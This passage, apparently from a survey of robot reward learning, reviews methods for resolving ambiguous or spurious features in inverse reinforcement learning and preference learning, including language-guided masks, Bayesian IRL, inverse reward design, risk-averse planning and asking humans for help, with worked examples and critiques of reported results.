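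Later work has reached similar conclusions. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) searches for the worst test environment consistent with the training data and the assumed causal diagram, and finds that IRM does much worse there than in its originally published tests. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 overfits when training environments are few. It extends the penalty to artificial variations of those environments. This improved results, but it can't add a kind of variation that nobody thought of.

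A penalty can also make the learner discard some stable features because the others are enough to predict well in training. *DivIL* (2025) calls this over-invariance. Suppose people carrying mugs avoid both spilling and blocking someone's view, and the same path usually achieves both. The learner might keep only one of these aims and ignore the other in a room where they conflict.

Experts may also differ for good reasons. In the blood pressure example, suppose 25% of one hospital's patients and 75% of another's have low blood pressure, and neither hospital records it. The doctors all choose correctly, so the first hospital gives treatment A to a quarter of its patients and the second to three quarters. A learner with a strong invariance penalty would treat this difference as a local habit and learn no preference between the treatments.

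## Letting people say which features matter

Varied demonstrations help a learner tell two features apart only if someone arranges for those features to vary independently. The person giving the demonstrations usually knows which feature matters and can say so in a few words. For example, they can tell the learner to keep the coffee away from anything that water would ruin, a rule it could not infer from a hundred more demonstrations of carrying coffee past the laptop.

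Demonstrations also give a poor picture of features that a person cares about but shows badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who keeps a cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, because controlling everything at once is hard. They give each feature $i$ its own reliability $\beta_i$ in the maximum-entropy model:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, f_i(\tau)\Big).$$

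The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i w_i$. If this product is near zero, the person may not care about the laptop ($w_i = 0$), or may care but not have paid attention to it ($\beta_i = 0$). More demonstrations of the same kind can't show which is true.

Their robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names the one the person is most likely not controlling, for example by saying it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, demonstrations given after such a sentence raised the reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after people watched the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that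 all four features mattered, so the sentence only pointed to the one missing from their demonstrations. The effect is small, and part of it may come from the learner, which gave the guided demonstrations more weight on the named feature.

### Teaching a feature directly

In an earlier approach, the person teaches the robot the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) start from a correction, such as a push that moves the arm away from the laptop. If the robot's existing features can't explain the push, the robot asks for "feature traces". For each trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is absent. A neural network learns a function that falls from about 1 to about 0 along every trace. An average trace had 39 positions, which gives 741 ordered pairs,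 so ten traces provide plenty of training data. Rewards built on these features were closer to the true reward across the arm's workspace than rewards that deep maximum-entropy IRL learned from full demonstrations. This held even when 12 people new to the method gave the traces in a simulator, while an expert gave the demonstrations on the real arm.

Bobu and colleagues told these people which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify a missing feature themselves. The network also had trouble with correlated inputs. It was hard to train on both positions and orientations, so the researchers selected by hand only the kind that the feature needed.

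A trace can be ambiguous too, because moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from a cup next to the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the person can instead replay the same arm movement and move an object until the result is acceptable. The arm's path stays fixed, so only the moved object can explain the correction. The researchers also taught robots to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. To do this, they added traces with a closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. In two of the models, the error for the closed cup fell almost to zero. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet studied how other people would choose between moving the robot and moving the scene.

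### Turning an instruction into a mask

An instruction is quicker to give than a set of traces. Masked IRL, which Hwang and colleagues tested on the mug handover, uses the language model GPT-4o to identify the relevant inputs from an instruction. The robot's state has 19 entries: 12 for the position and orientation of its hand, and 7 for the positions of the person, laptop and table. For each demonstration and its instruction $\ell$, GPT-4o returns a mask $m$, with a 1 for each relevant entry and a 0 for the rest. For "stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop.

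One network, $r_\theta(s \mid \ell)$, learns the rewards for all the instructions. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s \in \tau}\;\sum_{j\,:\,m_j = 0} |\Delta_j(s)|\Big].$$

The first term is the usual maximum-entropy loss. In the second, $\Delta_j(s)$ is the change in the reward for state $s$ after adding a random number between 0 and 1 to entry $j$. The inner sum covers only the irrelevant entries, so this term penalizes the network whenever changing one of them alters the reward.

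A simpler method would delete the irrelevant entries by setting them to zero. This works well with a perfect mask, but if the mask wrongly excludes an entry, the network can never use it. With the soft penalty, the data can still correct the mask. For example, the expert detours around the laptop nine times out of ten. If the mask wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, deletion forces the weight on avoiding it to 0, so the model takes the detour only half the time. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of weight, the weight rises until the gradient, $0.9 - P$, falls to 0.2. The model then takes the detour 70% of the time, with a weight of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, compared with 2.2 without the penalty. If the penalty is above 0.4 per unit, the weight stays at 0 and the soft mask is no better than deletion.

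A penalty has a different effect when two features are tied. The mug demonstrations don't determine how to divide the weight between "clear of the laptop" and "liquid clear of electronics", so any penalty on one of them, however small, moves all the weight to the other. A weak penalty can therefore resolve a tie and still be outweighed by clear evidence elsewhere. But if the mask excludes the wrong tied feature, the same weak penalty moves all the weight to the distractor, and there is no evidence in the demonstrations to correct the error.

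In simulation, Hwang and colleagues trained the network on 40 preferences and then fine-tuned it on 30 new ones. They measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than a network that received the instructions but no masks, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. With masks from GPT-4o, deletion did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, but the soft penalty still did better than the network without masks.

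For tests on a real robot arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers measured regret, the true reward lost by choosing the trajectory with the highest learned reward. Perfect masks reduced regret by 59.4% compared with the network without masks, and GPT-4o's masks reduced it by 44.8%. Mistakes in GPT-4o's masks therefore made regret about 36% higher than with perfect masks. The robot chose only among recorded test trajectories, so these results don't show what would happen if a policy optimised the reward freely, as in Tien's experiments.

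### When the instruction is vague

People often say "stay away" without saying from what, or just "table" without saying whether to go near it. Masked IRL gives another language model, GPT-5, the vague instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 then proposes a clearer instruction that would explain how the demonstration differs from the shortest path. If the arm swung wide of the laptop, "stay away" becomes "stay away from the laptop".

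This works when the words and the movement are ambiguous in different ways. If the arm moved away from both the laptop and the person, "stay away" could refer to either, and the language model is prompted to propose both versions. In a test with six simple preferences, the right instruction was among the proposals 76.4% of the time. GPT-5 proposed only 1.12 instructions on average, so it usually gave just one reading.

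The next table gives the precision and recall of the resulting masks. Precision is the share of entries marked relevant that were actually relevant, and recall is the share of relevant entries that the mask included.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Hwang and colleagues write that clarification improved all the measures, but recall fell slightly. After clarification, the masks left out about 12% of the relevant entries. Leaving out a relevant entry makes the penalty push the reward away from what the person asked for, which is worse than including an irrelevant one and leaving the learner with the ambiguity it started with.

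Masked IRL trained on clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than the network without masks trained on vague instructions. This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate set. A user couldn't identify that set without already knowing the right answers.

### Turning a reason into a direction

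ReCouPLe, which a different group of Hwang and colleagues developed for problems like the two boxes, learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations. The person picks the better of two trajectories and adds a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A trainable network turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi(\tau)$. A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is $\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta$, and ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

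$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel}^{\top}\theta$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp}^{\top}\theta$.

For example, let $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$, and suppose the preferred trajectory's vector exceeds the other's by $(1, 2)$. The reward difference is then 0.8 along the reason and $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ elsewhere. Ordinary preference learning uses the total, 2.0, which already gives the person's choice a probability of 88%. ReCouPLe also trains on the 0.8 alone, which gives the choice a probability of only 69%, so training increases that part.

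The two variants of the method treat the remaining 1.2 differently. ReCouPLe-EC (equality constraint) pushes it towards zero by adding a penalty equal to its square, 1.44, which suits trajectories that differ only in the stated reason. ReCouPLe-IC (inequality constraint) suits trajectories that differ in many ways. It only encourages the difference along the reason to be larger than the remaining difference, and also fits the total reward to the person's choice. Both variants limit how much of the total reward can come from the part along the reason.

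The network learns from the comparisons what to represent along the direction $\psi$, and nothing in these formulas requires that to be size. If the larger cube is always red, redness fits just as well. A second task with the same reason but a larger blue cube helps to rule out redness. Every colour-swap test of ReCouPLe included tasks with opposite colours, so a person who gives the same reason for only one task, with one colour scheme, might gain much less.

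This table gives the accuracy of the learned rewards after the colours were swapped, with the network trained on all four cube tasks. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Task | Numbers: no reasons | Numbers: EC | Numbers: IC | Images: no reasons | Images: EC | Images: IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 71% | 77% | 60% | 53% | 96% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
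| Place | 84% | 88% | 81% | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| Pull | 91% | 86% | 87% | 59% | 98% | 99% |

With numerical input, the equality version did slightly worse than training without reasons on the pulling task, and the inequality version did 11 points worse on picking. The gains with images were much larger. Some of these gains came from simply having reasons, since a cruder method that gave each reason its own score, without splitting the reward, reached 81% on picking and 83% on pulling. The number of training tasks also mattered with images. After training on only two, the equality version reached 71% on picking.

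In another test, the background colour indicated which trajectory was better, and the reasons varied between comparisons. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the inequality version was right 79% and 90% of the time on the two tasks, and the equality version 71% and 76%. The network trained without reasons was right only 37% and 23% of the time, so it usually ranked the worse trajectory higher.

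Transfer to a new task was weaker. The network was trained on pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall and lifting it past a wall, then tested on lifting it with no wall. Accuracy was 55% without reasons, 66% with the equality version and 63% with the inequality version, compared with 50% for guessing. Both versions also lost five to seven points on pushing around a wall, one of the training tasks.

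The method doesn't need a reason for every comparison. With reasons for a quarter of them, the equality version scored 78% on picking after the colour swap, compared with 82% when every comparison had one. Replacing the single reason with 16 paraphrases, some of which mentioned the cube's colour, raised the score to 87%. With reasons, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised the score from 73% to 91%, a larger gain than without them.

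### Reusing a reward on new objects

Masked IRL and ReCouPLe change how the robot learns its reward. GIFT, the method by Amin and colleagues, keeps the learned reward and changes how the robot describes a new scene to it. A language model first reads the demonstrations alongside ordinary trajectories from the same scenes, such as shortest paths, and infers what the person was trying to achieve. In a new scene, it maps each object to a training object that plays the same role under that intent, or labels it a distractor. If $f$ is this mapping, the robot scores a new trajectory $\tau'$ as

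$$\tilde R(\tau') = R(f(\tau')).$$

Only the identities of the objects change, while their positions and the arm's movements stay the same. With the intent "keep liquids away from things that water would damage", a phone maps to the laptop, so the robot applies the penalty it learned for the laptop and avoids carrying coffee over the phone.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. They divided more than 50 objects between training and testing. They compared GIFT with methods that match objects by appearance or by name, and with the same language model without the inferred intent. GIFT picked the better trajectory more often than any of these, beating the next best method by 7% on the mug and spill tasks and by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks.

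Matching objects by appearance or name can include irrelevant objects and miss relevant ones. A toothbrush resembles a paintbrush in shape and name, while modelling clay resembles it in neither, but of the two only the clay belongs in a bag for an art class. The matching methods made many such errors even when the researchers used the right answers to choose the best similarity threshold. Without the inferred intent, the language model often classified relevant objects as distractors. In a test on a real robot arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone with the valuables, and correctly ignored the other objects.

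The paper also gives a bound on the error that the mapping can introduce. Let $K$ measure the similarity of two states under the inferred intent, from 0 to 1, and suppose the learned reward never differs between two states by more than $L(1-K)$. Then

$$\big|\tilde R(\tau') - R(\tau')\big| \le L\sum_t \big(1 - K(f(s'_t), s'_t)\big).$$

This guarantees less than it seems to. In the program, $K$ is either 0 or 1, so every match counts as perfect and the bound is zero even when the match is wrong. Amin and colleagues note that the assumption calls for a continuous measure of similarity. The bound also compares GIFT's score with $R(\tau')$, the learned reward applied directly to the new objects, but that score can be arbitrary, which is the problem GIFT was designed to solve. Suppose the learned reward is 5 for packing a paintbrush and −3 for packing clay. Mapping the clay to the paintbrush is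 right, but it violates the bound's assumption. A more useful bound would compare GIFT's score with the person's true reward. Such a bound would require some limit on how often the language model infers the wrong intent.

### Where errors enter

The three methods ask for different things and leave different decisions to the language model.

| Method | What the person gives | What the language model decides | What a mistake does |
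|---|---|---|---|
| Masked IRL | Demonstrations with instructions | Which parts of the state matter | The reward ignores something relevant |
| ReCouPLe | Comparisons, some with reasons | How to represent the reason as a vector | The reward credits the wrong feature |
| GIFT | Demonstrations | The intent, and which objects serve it | The robot ignores a relevant object or reacts to an irrelevant one |

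GIFT relies on guesses more than the other methods because it gets the least input from the person. It also does its mapping after training, when the robot has no new demonstrations that could contradict a wrong guess. With Masked IRL and ReCouPLe, mistakes happen during training, when the data can sometimes correct them.

In all three, a mistake can replace an ambiguity with a confident error. Before it receives an instruction, a learner could in principle notice that two rewards fit the data equally well. After a wrong mask, only one of them has a low loss, so the learner can no longer detect the ambiguity. Suppose GIFT reads the mug demonstrations as "keep liquids away from electronics", when the person meant to keep them away from anything that water would damage. It then treats a watercolour on the desk as a distractor, and the robot carries the coffee over it. In the experiments, GIFT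 repeated each mapping ten times and took the most common answer, which removes occasional slips but not a consistent misreading. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT neither calibrates its confidence nor abstains when uncertain.

An incomplete reason can have a similar effect in ReCouPLe. Suppose someone prefers a path because it avoids spills and doesn't block their view, but mentions only the spills. The equality version then trains the reward not to depend on whether the view is blocked. The inequality version can keep some reward for a clear view, as long as avoiding spills accounts for more of the difference in reward between the paths.

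Hwang and colleagues assume that reasons are reliable, and they did not measure the effect of wrong reasons. But some of their simulated reasons were probably wrong. In the puck tasks, a program picked each reason at random, favouring the parts of the true reward on which the preferred trajectory did best. If that trajectory was ahead by 2 on one part and behind by 1 on another, the program would cite the second about 5% of the time. The results on the new task therefore include some of this noise, though not the effect of a person who consistently gives the wrong reason.

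The 36% increase in regret for Masked IRL is the clearest measurement of the harm such errors do. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) provides related evidence. It presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model after each spoken or typed correction to add missing features, broaden those that are too specific and remove irrelevant ones. When the same model rewrote the whole feature list in one step, its results were erratic. It scored 0.64 out of 1 when it only had to add a feature, but 0.99 when it had to add one and remove another. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in all seven such tests.

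Over a series of five corrections, methods that could only add features or only remove them got worse, because they accumulated irrelevant features and fitted the latest scene too closely. FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. Twelve people who tried FLEX rated it higher than both other methods for understanding their intent.

However, the researchers told these people what to prefer, and every preference was common sense: coffee away from electronics, a candle away from paper, a bowling ball away from glass. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the language model is unreliable when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. FLEX also uses corrections only to decide which features matter. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX doesn't use the correction to increase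 that feature's weight, which it has to learn from demonstrations.

Even telling Tien's feeding robot exactly which features matter would not have corrected its signed-distance error. An instruction to "watch the position of the spoon" names a feature the robot already had. But "stop at the mouth" would contain the missing information, if the learner could use it.

### Gaze

People also reveal what matters to them by where they look. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker to record where experts looked as they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. Their method is a form of behavioural cloning and doesn't infer a reward. It turns the gaze points into a map of each image, giving less weight to points from slightly earlier or later. During training, it penalises the network when the areas of the image that activate it most differ from the areas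 the expert looked at. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

Using gaze data raised the average Atari score by 13% over ordinary cloning. When the screen also showed the previous action, the distractor from de Haan's experiments, the gain was 27%. In the driving simulator, the gain was about 8% on both familiar and new routes. Gaze data is expensive to collect, but in two of the games the method still worked reasonably well with gaze for only 20% of the data.

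The method assumes that distractors don't affect where experts look, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that experts sometimes get distracted too. Gaze also shows only where the expert is looking. A glance at the laptop doesn't show whether the expert wants to approach or avoid it, and someone choosing between the two boxes looks at the same place to judge size as to judge colour.

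## Acting and asking while the reward is uncertain

A wrong mask or an incomplete reason can make a learner confident in one reward even though its demonstrations also fit others. The learner can instead keep every reward that fits and choose behaviour that none of them scores very badly. This can work even if the learner never finds out which reward is right. For example, if a robot carrying coffee can go around a box, it doesn't need to know whether the box contains electronics.

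### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the expert's actions as evidence about the reward. The learner starts with a prior $P(R)$, which says how plausible each reward is before any demonstration, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R)\prod_i \frac{e^{\alpha Q^{*}_R(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_a e^{\alpha Q^{*}_R(s_i,a)}}.$$

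Here $Q^{*}_R(s,a)$ is the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ is the learner's confidence in the expert. The result, called the posterior, is a probability distribution over rewards. Its average has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with a random walk that visits more plausible rewards more often.

When two features are perfectly correlated, the posterior shows the range of plausible weights, which a single estimate leaves out. In the two-box example, the expert's choices depend only on $w_{\text{size}} + 2w_{\text{colour}}$. Suppose there are enough demonstrations to fix this sum at 5, and the prior for each weight is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The posterior is then a narrow ridge along the line where the sum is 5. Its centre is at a size weight of 1 and a colour weight of 2, the same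 answer that the penalty on squared weights gave, but the weight on size could plausibly be anywhere from −2.5 to 4.5. More demonstrations with large red boxes would make the ridge thinner without shortening it.

When the robot has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one, the posterior gives the large blue box a 20% chance of being the better choice. The earlier learner did not indicate this uncertainty.

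However, the robot can still ignore the warning. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the best average result over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward. A fixed policy's total is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, so averaging the rewards gives the same result as averaging the totals. In the box example, the mean weights are 1 and 2, and the robot picks the small red box. It needs a different decision rule to use the uncertainty.

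### A stated reward as evidence

Engineers who write a reward by hand face a similar problem, because they usually have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain only these terrains, so the engineer doesn't think about lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally may later drive through lava.

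Inverse reward design treats the written reward $\tilde w$ as evidence about the true reward $w^{*}$, and only in the training environment $\tilde M$. It assumes that an engineer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^{*}, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M]\big).$$

The expectation is the true reward, averaged over the trajectories $\xi$ that a robot using $\tilde w$ would follow in training, and $\beta$ is how reliably the engineer designs rewards. No training trajectory touches lava, so the right-hand side doesn't depend on the weight on lava. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, even if the engineer gave lava a weight of zero.

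In one of the approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them. The written reward then gives the robot no more information about new terrain than demonstrations from the training maps would.

The same reasoning applies to correlated features. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but the new maps contained cells that one sensor read as grass and the other as the target. The written reward used only one sensor. The posterior gave equal weight to rewards that used the other, and a cautious planner went to the target that both sensors identified.

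### The average and the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' planner samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the trajectory with the best worst-case score across the sample. Suppose a delivery robot trained on carpet reaches a shiny floor it has never seen. A detour over carpet takes six steps, and the shortcut over the shiny floor takes two. Each step on carpet has a reward of −1. Two reward functions are equally likely, one that gives −1 for each step on the shiny floor and one that gives −4.

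| Route | Floor costs 1 per step | Floor costs 4 per step | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −2 | −8 | −5 | −8 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the shortcut, while one that plans for the worst case takes the detour. The detour earns 4 less reward than the shortcut if the floor is harmless and 2 more if it isn't.

In worst-case planning, the choice can depend on arbitrary constants. Adding 10 to every route's total under the second reward leaves the detour ahead of the shortcut by the same margin, but their scores become 4 and 2. The worst case is then −6 for the detour and −2 for the shortcut, so the cautious robot takes the shortcut. To prevent this, the planner has to compare each route with some reference under the same reward. If the reference is the detour, the shortcut scores +4 under the first reward and −2 under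 the second, whatever the constant. The detour scores 0 under both, so the robot takes it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the average features of the training behaviour worked best as the reference, probably because their test maps resembled the training map. Using the starting state as the reference makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is.

In simulation, an agent using inverse reward design with cautious planning entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. But such an agent also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give.

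### Choosing how cautious to be

A pure worst-case planner ignores probabilities. If the costly version of the shiny floor had a probability of 1% instead of 50%, the robot would still take the detour. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, mention a car that never merges onto a busy motorway as the kind of behaviour that attending only to unlikely disasters can produce. Their method, BROIL, maximises a mixture:

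$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}[V^{\pi}(R)].$$

The first term is the policy's average score over the posterior. The second, the conditional value at risk, is its average score over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the posterior. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the confidence in the expert above.) With $\alpha = 0.95$ and two equally likely rewards, the worst 5% of cases all have the costly floor. The shortcut scores $-5\lambda - 8(1-\lambda)$, which beats the detour's −6 when $\lambda$ is above two thirds. If the costly floor has a probability of 1%, the worst 5% contains mostly harmless cases and averages −3.2, so the robot takes the shortcut at any $\lambda$.

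BROIL can also score a policy by how much more or less reward it earns than the demonstrator. In a small grid, one demonstration avoided red squares. When the most cautious planner scored policies by total reward, it still crossed a red square, because ordinary squares might also carry penalties. It avoided red squares completely when it scored policies relative to the demonstrator.

The original method requires known dynamics and a finite set of states and actions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended it to continuous movement and unknown dynamics. In one task, a simulated robot had to collect litter from a white area and stay out of its grey border. Being in the white area was a distractor feature. The robot learned from only three comparisons between trajectories that a person had steered.

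In a second task, an arm had to reach a target after five comparisons, none of which showed the arm entering a certain region. In the test, this region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

| Method | Litter collected | Steps in grey border | Arm: steps at target | Arm: steps in unseen region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
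| Risk-averse GAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because both methods start from the same kind of posterior. The mean reward for the litter task gave roughly equal weight to being in the white area and to picking up litter, so the robot gained little by doing more than staying there. But many plausible rewards gave the white area a negative weight. Staying there scores badly under those rewards and collecting litter is safer, so the cautious method made the robot more active.

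For the arm, the weight on the unseen region ranged from −1 to +1. No comparison contained information about the region, but the mean weight happened to be positive, and the robot that planned with the mean often entered the region. The arm results varied a lot and come from three training runs, so the small difference in steps at the target means little.

Risk-averse GAIL did poorly because it guards against bad luck in the dynamics, which is a different risk from having the wrong reward.

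The objection that caution can freeze a robot therefore applies mainly to optimizing purely for the worst case, which an engineer can avoid by choosing a suitable $\lambda$. Javed and colleagues used 0.8 for the litter, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for an Atari boxing game. For the litter and the boxing game, they reported whichever value did best, which an engineer couldn't do without a true reward to test against. Training also became unstable when $\lambda$ was close to zero. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

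### Choosing what to ask

A robot can also reduce its uncertainty by asking a person to compare two trajectories. The usual way to choose the question is to maximise the information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights $w$ after an answer $q$. It equals

$$I(w;q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(q \mid w)],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer. The second removes unpredictability that would remain if the robot knew the reward, for example because the two trajectories are almost equally good.

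In the two-box example, asking about another large red box and small blue box is useless, since every reward on the ridge predicts the same answer. Asking about a large blue box and a small red one yields an expected 0.72 bits of information if the person answers without error, because the posterior splits 20 to 80 between the two answers. Either answer rules out part of the ridge.

This works only if the robot can show the right pair. In the offline preference tasks from Chen and colleagues, the learner could ask only about recorded trajectories. At most a tenth of these had low rewards, so recordings of an agent calming its glass of water away from the goal were probably scarce. Over the six tasks, neither choosing pairs by information gain nor an older method was reliably better than choosing at random, although in a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, information gain gave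 an average reward of 13.3, compared with 8.7 for random pairs.

Their own method, IMPEC, also uses information gain, but to choose single trajectories. It then places each one in a ranked list through a series of questions. A list of 30 gives up to 435 comparisons, many of them without further questions, because a trajectory preferred to the fifth on the list is also preferred to everything below it.

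With the same budget of 300 questions, IMPEC scored 17.7 on the lava task. In a separate test with 25 training runs for each version, it failed in 2, while random pairs and pairs chosen by information gain each failed in 6. With so few failures, that difference could be chance ($p = 0.08$). Random pairs needed about ten times as much data to give equally consistent results. However, one mistaken answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place in IMPEC's ranking and create many false comparisons.

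*CRED* (2026) designs the environment in which the robot asks its questions, because the environment affects what the robot can show. A learner can similarly choose the dynamics for a demonstration.

A posterior built from careless demonstrations can also lead the learner to ask about the wrong features. If someone keeps the mug upright but neglects its distance from people, the posterior may concentrate on the wrong weight for that distance. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) change the prior before the first question. They keep what the demonstrations revealed about well-controlled features, discard what they suggested about neglected ones, and push the weights of features that a language model considers irrelevant towards zero. Selecting questions by information gain then favours those about the neglected features. In simulation, the learned reward was 13.0%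 better than with the standard method after five questions, and up to 30.8% better in one setting.

In a study with 12 people, the new prior and a sentence telling people which feature to attend to both improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show what happens when the list is wrong. In simulation, asking people to attend to a single feature improved the reward for the first few questions and then made it worse, because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others.

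*Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that the most informative pairs are often mediocre behaviours that the current reward estimate scores equally, so the user sees no progress even as the estimate improves. Some informative trajectories are also too dangerous to perform. Merker and colleagues showed their trajectories in a simulator, and they note that a robot that shows only acceptable behaviour learns to overrate behaviour that people would reject.

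### When to act and when to ask for help

The robot on the shiny floor could ask about the floor before choosing a route. If the answer is certain to be right, the robot scores −2 or −6 with equal probability, an average of −4. The best average without asking is −5, so asking is worthwhile if the trouble to the person counts for less than 1 unit. A pure worst-case planner gains nothing from asking, because its worst result is −6 either way. A robot that is meant to ask for help must therefore give some weight to the average.

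Several recent systems decide when to defer or ask without using a posterior over rewards. *KnowNo*, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews, computes a set of plausible next actions. If the set contains only one action, the robot performs it. Otherwise, it asks. The robot uses past cases to calibrate the set so that it contains the right action at a chosen rate. This guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones, which is doubtful in long tasks and fails under distribution shift.

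Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, use a similar rule for devices that help people with daily activities. The device predicts what the user is about to do and helps only if its confidence is above a threshold. Raw confidence matched poorly with how often the predictions were right, and calibration reduced the mismatch about tenfold. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot learns to call an operator when help is likely to improve its progress, with a penalty for unnecessary alerts.

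A robot could apply the same kind of rule to rewards by finding the best action under each plausible reward, then acting if those actions match and asking if they don't. It would pick the large red box over the small blue one without asking, but would ask about the large blue box. Assistance games come closer to this, because the assistant starts out uncertain about the reward it shares with the user and learns from what the user does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained such an assistant to help build structures in Minecraft without knowing the plan. The method needs a model of how people respond, so a wrong assumption about people can cause errors, as it does in IRL.

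Asking matters most when a mistake can't be undone. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor forever or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, the agent can do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simple version of this idea, in which the agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about and asks otherwise. This requires a distance measure that captures the differences that matter between situations, but not a posterior over rewards.

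### When the uncertainty is itself wrong

A posterior can't include a reward that depends on a feature nobody modelled. In the blood pressure example, Bayesian IRL with records of 1,000 patients would put the advantage of treatment B between about 0.96 and 1.24. With more patients the range would shrink further, even though B is the wrong treatment for a quarter of patients. A cautious planner would still give everyone B, because B scores higher under every reward in the posterior.

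One reply is that the robot may be able to detect something new without having a feature that identifies it. In a harder version of the lava test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each cell and no feature for lava. The robot still avoided lava, because rewards that penalised its unfamiliar measurements fitted the training behaviour as well as the written reward did. The robot did much worse when it was given the output of a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, which removed the evidence that lava was new. This reply doesn't help in the blood pressure example, because blood pressure leaves no trace in the records.

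The learner can also check whether any modelled reward explains what the person did. Merker and colleagues cite several methods that flag input no reward explains. The result depends on how reliable the learner assumes people to be. If it assumes that doctors may err a quarter of the time, the reward for B explains the records perfectly. If it assumes that they rarely err, no reward explains the records, and the check flags them.

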